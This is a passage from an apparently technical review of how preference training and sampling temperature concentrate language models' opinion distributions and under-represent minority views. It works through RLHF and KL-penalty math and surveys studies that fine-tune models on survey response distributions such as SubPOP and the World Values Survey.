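Stated percentages are not a safe default, however. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared them with answer-token probabilities on the World Values Survey, calling the stated percentages the model's "knowledge" and the token probabilities its "behaviour". In three large open models, the two measures gave the same most likely answer on only 56% to 68% of questions. A model could therefore state that most people in a group would choose one answer, then choose another when asked to answer as a member of that group.

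Liu and colleagues also measured how spread out the distributions were, using normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability is on one answer and 1 when every answer is equally likely. Human answers averaged 0.77. Stated percentages were somewhat too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, and answer-token probabilities were much too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. Distributions that are too flat tend to overstate rare views, while those that are too concentrated tend to erase them.

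A model that spreads its percentages evenly across the possible answers will score well for any country whose opinions are evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about the country. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the percentages stated by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, matched their survey answers. They used an alignment score based on Wasserstein distance, where 1 is a perfect match. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. The model scored 0.888 for Mongolia, but a uniform guess would have scored 0.863 because Mongolian opinion is almost evenly divided on these questions. For the United States, the model scored 0.892 and a uniform guess 0.800. Despite the similar scores, the model improved on a uniform guess by 0.092 for the United States and by only 0.025 for Mongolia.

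Reporting a uniform baseline for each country would expose this. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) used a similar baseline, comparing models' answers to US census questions with both the real census results and a uniform distribution. Liu and colleagues instead propose blending the token probabilities with the stated percentages. They choose weights so that the blend usually keeps the most likely answer from the token probabilities and as much as possible of the shape of the stated percentages. Averaged over six models and three datasets, the blend's top answer matched that of the token probabilities 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages alone, but total variation distance from human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. Mongolia fell from second place to tenth in the OLMo ranking.

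The blend may be a better summary of a model, but researchers compute it afterwards, so it doesn't change the answers users receive.

### Which reading describes what users receive

The distribution that matters to users is the one measured by asking the same question in many separate conversations, with the product's instructions and settings. The percentages a model states describe that distribution only if the product reports public opinion as percentages, or if a program picks each answer at random, weighted by those percentages, as Meister and colleagues suggest for simulations.

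Answer-token probabilities are a closer guide to the answers users receive, but only under certain conditions. If the model replies with a single letter and the program samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the letters will appear at the measured rates. If the program always takes the most likely token instead, as Liu and colleagues assume in their account of behaviour, every user who asks the same question gets the same answer. A model whose probabilities for the climate question matched the population's perfectly would then behave like the majority-only model, with a total variation of 0.44. When a model writes a sentence instead of a letter, the first token may not predict the answer it gives. *My Answer is C* (2024) and *Look at the Text* (2024) both found such mismatches in instruction-tuned models.

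Grief-Albert and colleagues came closest to testing real replies. They posed 59 questions on economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey as an interview, without showing the answer options, and had another model sort the free-text replies into Pew's categories. The table gives the average total variation for three pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version. A uniform guess scored 0.271.

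| Model pair | Free-text replies: base | Free-text replies: post-trained | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the free-text replies much worse in all three pairs, even though it improved the stated percentages in two of them. Someone who tested only stated percentages could conclude that post-training had preserved or even improved the spread of opinion, while users were getting a far narrower range of replies. The sorting adds some error because the sorting model agreed only moderately well with a human expert (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). The models are also small, and developers of the largest models don't release base versions to compare.

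### Minority views that have no answer option

Even free-text replies lose information when researchers sort them into survey categories. Two people can give the same answer for different reasons, and a model can match the share of each answer while repeating only the most common reasons.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models preserve unusual opinions when they summarise public comments. The researchers asked 300 Americans for written opinions on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and had 18 models summarise them. A small judge model, trained on human ratings of other summaries, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1, because there were too many pairs for people to rate.

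The researchers converted each opinion into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, grouped the opinions by stance or topic, and labelled the most isolated ones in each group as minority opinions. "Minority" here therefore refers to how much an opinion differs from others in its group, not to a small share of the vote. One participant wrote that tariffs help restart conversations about race. A multiple-choice survey on whether tariffs are good or bad would have counted this person with everyone else who chose the same side.

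Across all models and questions, minority opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest, with the gap ranging from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001, so group size doesn't explain the result. A gap of 0.036 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is about half the difference in overall score between the best and worst models (0.622 and 0.550).

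The researchers also collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Those who said yes were also less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. This group overlapped by less than 10% with the people who held isolated opinions, and some of its members held common views that they wrongly thought were unusual.

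The main weakness is the judge, whose representativeness scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with human ratings. If the judge underrates how well a summary represents unusually worded opinions, some of the gap is measurement error. The random groups would not reveal this error because they contain mostly ordinary opinions. A summary also has limited space, so it may be reasonable to leave out an argument that appears only once.

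The study also can't show whether training caused the gap, because it tested finished models without comparing them to the same models before preference training. It also measured how the models summarize opinions given in the prompt, not how often they express each view themselves. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give the same comments to a model before and after a single training stage and have people as well as the judge rate the summaries.

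## Why standard preference training favours the majority

RLHF trains a model to produce responses that score highly. It does not reward the model for expressing each view in proportion to how many people hold it, so minority views can be underrepresented.

### From a 51–49 split to 100–0

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start with a prompt that has two possible responses. 51% of raters prefer the first and 49% prefer the second. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry assumption, which links scores to preferences:

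share preferring y₁ to y₂ = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

where r is the reward model's score. For a 51–49 split, the first response has to score higher by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. A reward model with this gap is perfectly accurate, since the small difference in scores reflects how evenly the raters are divided.

Suppose training maximises only the average score. If the first response scores 0.04 and the second scores 0, a policy that gives the first response 51% of the time averages about 0.020. At 90% the average is 0.036, and at 100% it is 0.04. Any probability on the second response lowers the average, so the best policy never gives it. A 99–1 split in preferences would lead to the same policy.

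### What the KL penalty changes

Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the policy π maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over the policy's responses, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms gives

β E_π[ln(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) − ln π(y)]

The expression π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) gives each response a positive weight. Dividing the weights by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, π\*. The objective is then

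β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy has no effect on Z, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\* itself:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

For the climate question, suppose the reward r(y) for each answer y is log s(y), where s(y) is the share of the population that gives that answer. Then exp(r(y)/β) equals s(y)^(1/β), and the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × s(y)^(1/β).

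If the reference model is uniform and β is 1, this is s(y), and the policy matches the population. But a reference model that already matches the population contributes another factor of s(y), so at β = 1 each share is squared. "Somewhat good" becomes 0.56² = 0.3136, "very bad" becomes 0.08² = 0.0064, and the five squares add up to 0.3848. After dividing by that total, "somewhat good" has risen from 56% to about 81%, and "very bad" has fallen from 8% to about 1.7%.

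| Reference model and penalty | Power of s(y) | Somewhat good | Somewhat bad | Very bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, β = 1 | 1 | 56% | 24% | 8% |
| Matches population, β = 10 | 1.1 | 59% | 23% | 7.0% |
| Matches population, β = 1 | 2 | 81% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Matches population, β = 0.1 | 11 | 99.99% | 0.009% | less than one in a billion |

A stronger penalty reduces the shift towards the majority, but a matched reference model keeps its exact shares only if the penalty is so strong that training changes nothing. Developers tend to choose weak penalties. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range for β as 0.01 to 0.1 for both DPO and RLHF, since the two have the same optimum in theory. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. The 51–49 split becomes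 about 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01.

Other combinations of β and reference model can match the population, but only if the reference model is off by exactly the right amount on every question. When β is below 1, the reference model has to lean against the majority. At β = 0.5, for example, it would have to give "very bad" seven times the probability of "somewhat good". When β is above 1, the reference model has to lean towards the majority, but less strongly than the population does.

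### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the reward equals the logarithm of each view's share. The second assumption is strong because it implies that people choosing between "somewhat good" and "very bad" split 56 to 8, or 87.5% to 12.5%. The people whose own answer was "very good" would have to split in that ratio too, although nearly all of them would presumably choose "somewhat good". A reward fitted to real comparisons therefore need not equal the logarithm of the share. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such a reward ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative.

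The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. For example, doubling every reward makes a β of 1 act like a β of 0.5. A β of 1 is therefore special only when the rewards are on the logarithmic scale used here.

If developers keep only the majority's verdict on each comparison, as Halpern and colleagues report that many do for prominent systems, the reward model is trained on a 51–49 split as if it were unanimous. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, a unanimous preference would require an infinite gap in scores, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Even with a uniform reference model and β = 1, training can't recover the minority's 49% share.

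The formula also does not always favour the majority. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human opinion depends on the reward, the reference model and the human target. For example, if people prefer A to B by 60 to 40 but the reference model gives A only 30%, the optimum at β = 1 gives A about 39%, which underrepresents the majority view. At β = 0.1 the reward outweighs the reference model, and A gets 96%. Majority amplification is therefore most predictable with the weak penalties that Slocum and colleagues describe.

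There is also a good argument for some amplification. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset of human comparisons they used, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If 30% of raters choose a worse response by mistake, a model that matches the ratings will give the worse response 30% of the time. Sharpening the distribution removes such errors, much as a majority vote does. But the formula treats a rater's mistake and a sincere minority opinion identically.

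### Why a low temperature has the same effect

Even a perfectly matched model can under-represent minority views when a program samples from it at a temperature below 1. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the probabilities are squared as before, and "somewhat good" rises to about 81% while "very bad" falls to 1.7%. At T = 0.7, the figures are 69% and 4.3%.

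The effects of training and sampling compound. Sampling at T = 0.5 after preference training at β = 1 raises the original shares to the fourth power. "Very bad" then appears about 4 times in 10,000 answers instead of 800.

In principle, raising the temperature to T = 2 restores the original shares from the squared distribution when each answer is a single token. This works less well for longer replies because the higher temperature also makes nonsense tokens more likely at every step. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At normal temperature, it often reused the same name for the doctor. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many strings that were not words.

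### Preference collapse and the entropy remedy

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse and trace it partly to the reference model. When β is 1 and there are two responses, the trained model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the reference model gives the first response 99% and the second 1%, and 70% of raters prefer the second, the trained model gives the second only about 2.3%. Replacing the KL penalty with other common measures of divergence doesn't help, because the reference model's probabilities still affect the result.

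To see how often reference models are this lopsided, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. The reward model's preferences were much more even.

They suspect that response length explains part of this. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of about 0.5, ten extra tokens make a response about 1,000 times less likely. This weakens the result as evidence about opinions. A view's share is the total probability of the thousands of different texts that can express it, so one text can be far less likely than another even when the views they express are equally common.

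As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's responses are. The new objective is

E_π[r(y)] − E_π[ln π(y)]

where the second term, including its minus sign, is the entropy. The best policy is now proportional to exp(r(y)), with no reference model and no β. They also prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, no other bonus that depends only on the policy's own probabilities has this property.

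On the climate question, with the reward again equal to the logarithm of each share, the matching model has the highest total of average reward and entropy. Its average reward is −1.21 and its entropy is 1.21, for a total of zero. The uniform model has an average reward of −2.03 and an entropy of 1.61, for a total of −0.42. The majority-only model has a reward of −0.58 and zero entropy, for a total of −0.58.

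With only five possible answers, the entropy bonus works perfectly. But in free text, almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over them. Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens it generates. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 7 after standard RLHF and 2,344 after RLHF with the entropy bonus. In one example, a Llama-2-7B model trained with the bonus repeated the word "thank" over and over.

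They therefore made the bonus conditional. Responses whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty. This produced readable text, but it made the method depend on the reference model again. Matching is now guaranteed only for responses above the threshold, so a view that the reference model rarely expresses may lose that guarantee.

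To evaluate the conditional version, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses for test prompts and calculated the KL divergence between the language model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. The table shows the average divergence with the best threshold they tried in each case.

| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Conditional remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
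| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

Their headline improvements of 29% and 41% were measured at different settings, β = 1 for Llama and β = 0.1 for OPT. At β = 0.1, Llama improved by only about 13%.

More importantly, Xiao and colleagues measured matching against the reward model's preferences rather than people's. They also divided the rewards by β before calculating the target. They argue that this can correct a reward model whose scores are on the wrong scale. But if the scores already reflect a 60–40 split accurately, dividing them by a β of 0.1 turns the target into 98–2. A model could then get a perfect score for matching while giving the answer preferred by the 40% only 2% of the time.

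The models trained with the remedy were not more varied either. In the Llama test at β = 1, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. The experiment shows that the method brings a model closer to its reward model, but not that any minority of people regained its share.

Slocum and colleagues propose a more flexible version called Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty keeps the policy's responses both likely under the reference model and varied, and their method weights these two effects separately. If λ is the weight on variety, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/λ) × s(y)^(1/λ). With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, a policy trained from a matched reference model would give "somewhat good" 59% and "very bad" 7.0%, much closer to the true shares than standard training gets at the same β.

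In practice, the best results came from a λ between β (standard training) and 1, because quality fell when variety had too much weight. Developers who want the best-quality text would therefore choose a setting that still favours the majority.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

Any method that matches a reward model will reproduce its errors. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured how closely seven open reward models reflected people's opinions. She had each model score every answer to a survey question, then converted each score r into a share by dividing exp(r) by the sum of exp(r) over all the answers. These are the shares that Xiao and colleagues' original remedy would produce if the survey answers were the only possible responses.

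The shares came from two sources of human opinion. On PRISM, the dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. On 493 questions from OpinionQA, Elle ranked 60 demographic groups by how well each reward model matched them. The rankings were fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67, which suggests that the models' errors were related. The models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked lower. Elle found no evidence that describing the target group in the prompt overcame these biases.

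The ranking of groups is more informative than the overall scores. As in the Mongolia example, nearly uniform shares can score well where opinion is evenly divided, so some of the gap between 0.732 and 0.930 may come from the scale of the scores.

Elle also writes that reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same language model. That is true if training maximises the reward alone, but with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores matters as well as their order. Two reward models can both rank A above B, one by a margin that represents a 51–49 split in preferences and the other by a margin that represents 80–20. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the first gives a language model that chooses A 60% of the time, and the second gives one that does so 99.9999% of the time.

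### Measurements before and after alignment

The first evidence that alignment narrows opinion came from surveys. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared original and tuned versions of early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and found that the tuned versions were less similar to the American public. That year, Durmus and colleagues also found that a tuned model concentrated its probability on a few answers where human opinion was spread out, though they had no untuned version for comparison.

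In *Position*, Sorensen and colleagues extended the comparison. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between model and human answers, averaged over five prompts, on GlobalOpinionQA and on a 120-question personality test. LLaMA appears twice in the table because they tested two tuned versions, Alpaca and Tulu.

| Model | US opinion: before | US opinion: after | Personality: before | Personality: after |
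|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Alpaca) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| LLaMA (Tulu) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The distance grew in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about both GPT-3 results because they couldn't confirm that OpenAI had made the "after" model by tuning the "before" model.

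The pretrained models were already poor matches. Every one of them was further from American opinion than the Japanese public was, and American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart. Like the later *Spectrum Tuning* results, these results can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, challenge the view that alignment removes diversity. They re-examined earlier reports that aligned models give less diverse answers to open-ended questions, and concluded that two changes explain most of the loss. Aligned models give fewer irrelevant or unhelpful answers, and their longer replies combine views and other information that a pretrained model would spread over several replies.

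How much diversity a model appears to lose therefore depends heavily on how a researcher classifies its replies. One prompt in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* asks a language model to label each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other". A pretrained model might answer yes 70 times and no 30 times, while an aligned version sets out both sides all 100 times. The aligned model's replies would all be labelled "both", which looks like collapse, even though every reply includes the minority's case.

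This is a strong objection to treating every fall in variety as a loss of minority views, but it doesn't explain the survey results, because a multiple-choice answer can express only one view. A reply that covers both sides also doesn't preserve proportions. It may give equal space to views held by 70% and 30% of people, which helps the minority, or it may mention the 30% in a single dismissive clause. A simulated survey needs one answer per person, so 100 balanced replies can't replace 70 yeses and 30 noes.

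### Views that become hard to elicit

A model that no longer gives a minority view by default might still give it when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether this ability survives training. They used everyday dilemmas from CDEval, a set of questions about cultural values, where the two possible actions reflect opposing values such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side and kept all questions about work and family out of training.

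Supervised fine-tuning made the models choose the trained side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With more training, they stopped choosing the other side even when the prompt explicitly told them to choose it. DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1 had similar effects, which were larger when the KL penalty was weaker. The changes carried over to questions about work and family and to free-text answers, although the models could still argue for the opposing side in their own words for some time after they stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions.

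The models had mostly lost the ability to tell which answer fitted the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama model to identify the answer that matched each side. Its success at recognising both sides and at following instructions to take either one rose from near zero to more than 90%, while its default answers stayed mostly the same. The recognition questions were worded like the instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice with similar prompts.

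The experiment shows that one-sided training can make a view hard to recover with a prompt, which matters to anyone who plans to simulate a minority by asking a model to play its members. It doesn't show a majority being amplified, because the training data in the main runs unanimously favoured one side, so a model that always chose that side was matching its data. Dierking and colleagues also don't claim that the experiment describes commercial models, whose training combines many goals.

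They also propose a remedy that works on views instead of individual texts. It keeps the reward and the KL penalty and adds a second penalty, with weight γ, when the shares of the views in the model's responses diverge from a chosen target. On the climate question, with a matched reference model, β = 1 and the true shares as the target, "very bad" gets 1.7% of responses under standard training. The new penalty raises this to 3.8% at γ = 1 and 7.0% at γ = 9. Within each view, the relative probabilities of different responses are the same as under standard RLHF, so in theory the model can improve its wording without changing how often it expresses the view.

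To apply this to free text, Dierking and colleagues use one language model to identify the relevant prompts and another to place each response on a scale between the two sides. In two preliminary tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model moved towards the side they rewarded on one value and closer to the target they set on another.

However, their method pools the responses to all relevant prompts before comparing them with the target. They argue that in real use, balance across many requests matters more than variation when someone repeats the same request. But a model could then meet a 50–50 target by always taking the individualist side on half the questions and the collectivist side on the other half, so each question would only ever get one side.

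## Training on survey response distributions

Preference training estimates how common a view is from comparisons between responses. When a survey has already measured the share of people who hold each view, developers can train the model directly on those shares.

The prompt contains a survey question with lettered options and, if the target is a particular group, a line describing it, such as "lives in the South". Developers compare the model's rescaled probabilities for the letters with the group's real answers. The loss is cross-entropy:

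L = −Σ_y P(y) ln Q(y)

where P(y) is again the human share and Q(y) the model's probability. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same formula, but P is 1 for a single correct answer and 0 for the rest.

### Why the loss is smallest at a match

Cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

−Σ_y P(y) ln Q(y) = −Σ_y P(y) ln P(y) + KL(P ‖ Q)

The cross-entropy loss is the sum of the entropy of the human answers, which training can't change, and the KL divergence from the population's distribution to the model's, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The lowest possible loss on the climate question is therefore 1.21, the entropy of the American answers. Minimising the KL divergence is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy, and some papers describe the training that way.

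Each training step changes the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's logit is Q(y) − P(y). If the model gives "very bad" a probability of 3% when 8% of Americans chose it, the slope is −0.05, so the next step raises that answer's score. When the model's probability is 8%, the slope is zero and the score doesn't change.

Training on the majority label sets the target to 100% for "somewhat good", so training would continue even after the model matched the public perfectly. At that point, the slope would still be −0.44 for "somewhat good" and +0.08 for "very bad". Training would raise the probability of "somewhat good" and lower that of "very bad" until the minority answers had almost no probability.

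Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same survey questions in two ways, using either the majority answer or the full distribution of answers as the target. They then measured the average Wasserstein distance from human answers on about 500 new questions. The distance was 0.173 without fine-tuning, 0.163 after training on majority answers, and 0.106 after training on full distributions. They also tried repeating each question 50 or 100 times, giving each copy a single answer so that the answers appeared in the same proportions as in the survey. This worked nearly as well (0.110 and 0.107) but needed far more computation.

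Training on majority labels didn't make the model worse than no training, probably because the test questions were new. A model that can't tell which answer is most popular will spread its probability across the answers, but that spread reflects its own uncertainty rather than how divided people are. It will make the same prediction for a 51–49 question and a 90–10 question if it is equally sure which side leads.

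Suh and colleagues also tried training on Wasserstein distance, which produced about the same Wasserstein distances but higher KL divergence. This is probably because the model gave very low probabilities to some answers that people do choose, an error that KL divergence penalises heavily and Wasserstein distance may penalise only slightly. Cross-entropy is therefore the safer choice for minority views.

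### Answers of several tokens

When answers are longer than one token, developers can arrange them as a tree. Suppose the model has to write out its answer to the climate question and each word is one token. The first word should be "somewhat" 80% of the time (56% + 24%), "very" 14% and "no" 6%. After "somewhat", the next word should be "good" 70% of the time and "bad" 30%. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the answer's original share, so "somewhat good" gets 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. Training applies cross-entropy at every fork, and the total loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the survey's at all of them.

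*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, a 2026 workshop paper by Nelson Jo, uses this method with extra weight on the first token, because an error there affects everything after it. Later points where answers diverge all get equal weight in training, including those that only a minority's answers reach.

### SubPOP and groups within one country

Suh and colleagues' dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions. For training, they took 3,229 from 53 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel and calculated the share of each of 22 groups of Americans that chose each answer. This gives about 70,000 pairs of a group and its answer distribution. The other 133 questions are a test set from the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago runs with its own respondents and methods. The second test set is a subset of OpinionQA, made up of contentious Pew survey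 questions that they left out of training.

The table gives the average Wasserstein distance over all questions and the 22 groups. The untrained models received the same group descriptions as the trained ones.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Pew questions, untrained | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| New Pew questions, trained | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
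| General Social Survey, untrained | 0.206 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, trained | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

A uniform guess scored 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, so the smallest untrained model was hardly better than guessing. Suh and colleagues report that training improved scores by up to 46%, although the averages for the Pew questions imply 32% to 40%. Even a perfect model would not score zero, because the survey results contain sampling error. Resampling the same respondents gave a distance of about 0.03. On the Pew questions, training closed 41% to 49% of the gap between the untrained model's score and that distance.

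The gains varied by topic. In the three smaller models, the distance fell by more than half on questions about trust in science but by only 24% to 30% on questions about guns, a topic that none of the training surveys focused on.

These were all base models. Suh and colleagues also trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which started much further from human opinion (0.308 on the Pew questions) because it put most of its probability on one letter. Training reduced that distance to 0.109, almost the same as the base model's. On the General Social Survey, the chat model reached only 0.148, compared with 0.121 for the base model. Training on answer shares can undo much of the narrowing from earlier training stages, but it worked less well on a different kind of survey.

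### Results for small groups

Every group contributed the same number of training examples, so Muslims, at 0.7% of respondents, had as much influence on training as white Americans, at 66%. Suh and colleagues think this is why all 22 groups improved by similar amounts. For Llama-2-7B, training closed between 38% and 54% of each group's gap. The two smallest groups in the table below, Hindus and Muslims, were at the bottom of that range.

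| Group | Share of respondents in one 2021 survey | Sampling floor | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.1% | 0.012 | 0.176 | 0.097 |
| Black | 9.6% | 0.031 | 0.151 | 0.102 |
| Asian | 4.8% | 0.051 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Jewish | 2.0% | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.124 |
| Hindu | 0.9% | 0.079 | 0.211 | 0.160 |
| Muslim | 0.7% | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.159 |

The trained model looks much worse for Muslims than for white Americans, but part of the difference is survey error. The model's distance from a group's true opinions can differ from the measured distance by at most the survey's error. If the sampling floor is a fair estimate of that error, the true distance is between 0.085 and 0.109 for white Americans and between 0.07 and 0.25 for Muslims. Based on these surveys, the model could be anywhere from slightly better for Muslims to more than twice as bad.

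The same noise also affects training. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* argues that conventional fine-tuning mostly fits the answer shares in the training data and has difficulty improving on their accuracy. The paper proposes also training the model on how answers shift between respondents' backgrounds, and reports that this reduces the real data needed by 53% to 69%.

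Suh and colleagues then tested groups whose labels were not in the training data. The model did about as well on the four age groups as on the groups it had trained on, closing 45% of the gap on average. It did worst on people who gave their race as "other" (28%) and on Orthodox Christians (30%). These groups were not entirely new to the model, because their members were also counted in the training data as women, Democrats or Southerners. A group's views are easier to predict when they lie between or just beyond those of groups in the training data. "Very conservative" Americans, for instance, had the largest gain (56%), and the training data included conservatives. "Other" covers people of many backgrounds and has no closely related group in the training data. Suh and colleagues did not test combinations such as young Muslim women.

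### New countries and new questions

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same kind of loss on the World Values Survey, with countries instead of groups. They trained seven models on 46 countries, then tested them on other countries, other questions or both. As a control, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one.

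The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Test | Untrained | Trained, random country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Training questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
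| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

New questions were harder for the model than new countries. On new questions, it did no better for countries in its training data than for other countries. This pattern is less clear in the three Qwen models, for which new questions were harder by Wasserstein distance but mostly not by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

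In a control where the prompt named a random country, the model kept about 82% of its improvement on average. It had therefore mostly learned how people in general spread their answers to survey questions, rather than how countries differ. Naming the right country added about 0.055 on training questions but only 0.02 to 0.03 on new ones.

Cao and colleagues also found that the models' predictions differed less from country to country than real answers do, with or without training. One reason to expect this is the loss used in training. If the training data leave it equally likely that 10% or 30% of a country holds a view, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average, 20%. A model trained this way will therefore make predictions for unusual countries that are too close to the typical answer whenever it has too little information about them. It will overstate some minority views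 and understate others, and the errors will be largest for the most distinctive populations.

The model may do well on training questions partly because it has memorized the answer format. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, the score on training questions in medium-GDP countries fell from 0.890 to 0.815. They call this drop small, but it is larger than the benefit of naming the right country.

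Training raised the Llama model's score on a separate set of Pew questions from about 0.62 to 0.76, and its most likely answer matched the public's most popular one 56% of the time. Cao and colleagues advise against using models, specialised or not, to simulate survey distributions today.

### What temperature can and can't fix

Tuned models concentrate probability too heavily, so a developer might try raising the temperature instead of training. Jo compared the two on OpinionQA with a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct. The figures are average Wasserstein distances.

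| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, held-out questions | 0.13 |

Temperature divides every logit by the same positive number, so the answers keep their order. If a model gives "somewhat bad" more probability than "somewhat good", a higher temperature can bring the two closer to equal but can't put "somewhat good" ahead. Temperature therefore can't correct a model that ranks a minority answer above the majority's. Fine-tuning can, because it can change the logits by different amounts.

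Choosing the best temperature for each question worked well only because Jo used the human answers to choose it, and nobody has those for a new question. The fine-tuned model scored nearly as well without them. But Jo split the questions at random, so the training set could include questions similar to a held-out one from the same survey. Suh and colleagues used a harder test that held out whole surveys.

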